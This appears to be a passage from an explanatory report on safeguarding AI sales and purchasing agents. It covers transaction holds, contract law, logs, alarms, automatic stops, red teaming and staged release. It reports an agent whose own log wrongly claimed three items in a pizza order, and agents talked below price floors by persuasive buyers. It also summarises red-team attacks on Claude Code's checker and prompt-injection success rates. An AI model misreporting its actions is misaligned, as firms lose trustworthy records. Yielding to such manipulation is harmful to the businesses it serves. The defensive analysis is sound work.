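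Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales, five of which lose $40 each, and a one-day hold lets staff catch four of the five. The hold saves $160 but delays 995 good orders, which may be worthwhile for forklifts but not for coffee. Some transactions can't be undone. The newsroom returned its PlayStation, but a shop can't take back snacks that people have eaten, and cryptocurrency transfers like the one that emptied Freysa's pool usually can't be reversed.

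If the other party refuses to cancel, the law may well leave the loss with the agent's principal. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed its terms. Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it doesn't help a firm whose own agent made the error. In *Quoine v B2C2* ([2020] SGCA(I) 02), a platform had reversed trades in which programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. On the question of mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, a test that is hard to apply to a language model whose developer can't foresee its offers. A principal deceived by forged documents, however,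 may be able to cancel the deal or sue for fraud, if it can find the fraudster.

A principal can also be liable for what its agent tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned false information rather than a bad bargain. Princeton University therefore reads the case too broadly when it cites it as establishing that organisations bear legal responsibility for their agents' outputs. Whether the principal can recover anything from the company that supplied the agent depends largely on their contract.

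### Logs and alarms

A firm needs a reliable log to discover a bad deal in time and to prove what happened in a dispute. The software around the agent should write the log, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In one session of a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent's record showed that it had added three items to a pizza order. The participant believed the record, but the basket held only two items.

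An alarm based on the agent's log can't prevent the first loss, but it can limit repeated ones. It can also detect when buyers keep talking the agent down to just above its price floor, which the floor itself doesn't prevent. Suppose that 2 per cent of a shop's sales normally close within ten cents of the floor. If sales are independent, five such sales in a row would happen by chance about three times in a billion, so they probably mean that a buyer has found a story that persuades the agent to lower its price. The alarm would miss a swindler who used the same story once a month under different names.

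The software can also stop the agent without waiting for anyone to read the log. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the checker has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* describes negotiations in which coded rules detected repetition or deadlock by the third or fourth message, which limited the cost regardless of what the models wrote. Such rules will end some slow but promising negotiations.

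A trick that works on one firm's agent may work on every other agent built on the same model, so other firms can learn from its incidents. Princeton University recommends a shared reporting system like aviation's, where crews can report safety problems anonymously. However, logs take up staff time and may contain customers' private messages.

### Red teaming the whole system

The firm also needs to attack its own safeguards, because a price floor that doesn't account for discounts can seem to work until a buyer asks for one. Strategies generated from Wikipedia, as Huang and colleagues recommend, can supply part of the test. A seller's test should count sales at $4.01 as well as sales below $4, and include discounts, split orders and unusual currencies. It should also include strange but true claims, like the onion law, or the agent may end up refusing honest customers.

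There is some evidence that fixing the weaknesses red teams find also helps against new attacks. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker in Claude Code, shared the attacks that worked, and kept a second set secret. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo wrote both sets, so the improvement could be smaller against a different attacker.

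In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the checker switched on. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without the checker, so the test provides almost no information about how much protection it adds. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the protected system might succeed more often.

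### Releasing the agent in stages

A firm can build trust in these safeguards gradually. It can first let the agent propose deals while staff make the real ones, and compare the results. It can then let the agent make up to 100 real deals a week, each for at most $20, which would limit spending on bad purchases to $2,000 a week even if every deal went wrong. If the results are good, it can raise the limits.

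Princeton University recommends setting reliability thresholds for each such step, with higher ones for agents that handle money, and repeating the tests after model updates. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. Many firms seem to be cautious already. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

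The main drawback is delay, and an early stage can also make the agent look safer than it is. The newsroom machine became lenient only after nearly 70 journalists had joined, so a trial with a dozen friendly customers would have missed the problem. Each stage should therefore include people with a reason to break the agent, such as a reward for getting it to sell below its price floor. The firm should also decide in advance which failures would send the agent back a stage, because it will be tempted to excuse them once the agent is saving money.
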